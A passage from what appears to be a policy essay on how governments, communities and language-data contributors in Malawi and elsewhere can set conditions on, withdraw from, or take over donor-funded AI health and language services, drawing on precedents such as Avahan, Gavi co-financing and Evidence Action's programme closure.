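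Kalibata kept the post and the summit went ahead. Organisers gave human rights a more visible place in the programme, probably in part because of the criticism, but the boycotters did not get the rules on corporate influence they wanted. The boycott also kept those groups out of the national discussions in which governments wrote their food plans. But it made it harder for the organisers to claim that small farmers supported the result.

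Leaving the language coalition would have more effect if the member contributed something hard to replace, and not only its name. Masakhane's researchers, for example, could be hard to replace. The charter could require the secretariat to publish a departing member's reasons, unedited, on the page that lists the signatories. It could also give the board 60 days to respond before the member leaves, which would let the member use the threat of leaving.

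Individual speakers have weaker options for leaving. Malawi's data law lets them withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make earlier uses unlawful. If a speaker asks a company to erase their data, the company must also take reasonable steps to tell others it knows are using the data. If downloads are anonymous, nobody knows who those others are, which is another reason to make users register. Even with registration, the coalition should tell speakers before they record that it cannot fully reverse publication.

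### What a government can do

A government can refuse a donated service, but this may deprive its citizens of something they need. During the 2002 food crisis, Zambia rejected genetically modified maize while millions of its people were short of food. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted it on condition that it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant the seed. A ministry could likewise accept an AI assistant that tells callers about clinic hours but refuse one that advises on symptoms until it has passed a local test.

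Governments can set conditions most effectively before the service starts, when the donor still wants their agreement. Malawian law already requires organisations to give the regulator an impact assessment before automated processing of personal data begins. The ministry could also require the developer to accept the jurisdiction of Malawian courts, name a person in the country to handle complaints, and agree to the compensation levy. Small countries negotiate from a weak position, but several of them could set the same conditions, and governments on the coalition's board could make those conditions standard for every member.

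Gates's own report calls for countries and communities to decide how data is managed and protected, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*. Malawi does not require companies to store data in the country. They may send it abroad if the recipient is bound to protect it adequately, if the speaker agrees after hearing the risks, or in a few other cases. A stricter rule would keep recordings within reach of Malawian courts, but the hospital might then have to run a smaller model on local computers, which could make more mistakes in Chichewa. Storing the recordings in Malawi and sending the developer only what it needs for each call would be a reasonable compromise.

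Citizens can also go to court if their government has agreed to too much. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court suspended the sharing of health data under a new agreement with the United States, after a consumer group challenged it.

Taking over a service is the hardest option, and a ministry may have to do it with little warning. BusinessGhana's *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (2025) reports that global health aid was 26.9% lower in 2025 than in 2024. Services also close because they fail. Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers at village water points, hired outside evaluators in Malawi and Uganda, who found about 70% fewer people with detectable chlorine in their water than the charity's own monitoring had indicated. It decided to close the Malawian programme over 24 months, which affects hundreds of thousands of people in the two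 countries. The charity deserves credit for publishing the result, and two years gives the government time to find another way to treat the water.

An AI phone line can close much faster. The Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* describes health workers at a Kenyan maternity hospital using AI tools to identify high-risk patients. If a hospital like that loses its tool overnight, nurses who have come to rely on it may miss patients they would once have spotted. Besides a notice period, the contract should require a period in which staff work without the tool. If a phone line closes, it should pass callers to a nurse.

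The foundation has handed over a large programme before. In 2003 it started Avahan in India to prevent HIV among the people most at risk, and from 2009 it transferred the programme to the Indian government in stages. Before the transfer, Avahan's managers brought costs and staffing closer to what the government could afford. Researchers who followed the transfer found that most services continued, although some community work declined. India had a national AIDS programme with its own budget to take on Avahan. Malawi has much less money, so it would need a smaller service or a longer transfer.

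Gavi makes countries share the cost of vaccines from the start, and their share rises as they get richer. The same could work for the phone line. At eight cents a call, three million calls a year cost $240,000. The ministry could pay nothing in the first year and another quarter of the bill each year after that, reaching the full amount in the fifth year. Over the five years, it would pay half of the $1.2 million total. If it refused to pay its $60,000 in the second year, it would be telling the funder that it did not think the line was worth keeping, and there would still be time to change the service.
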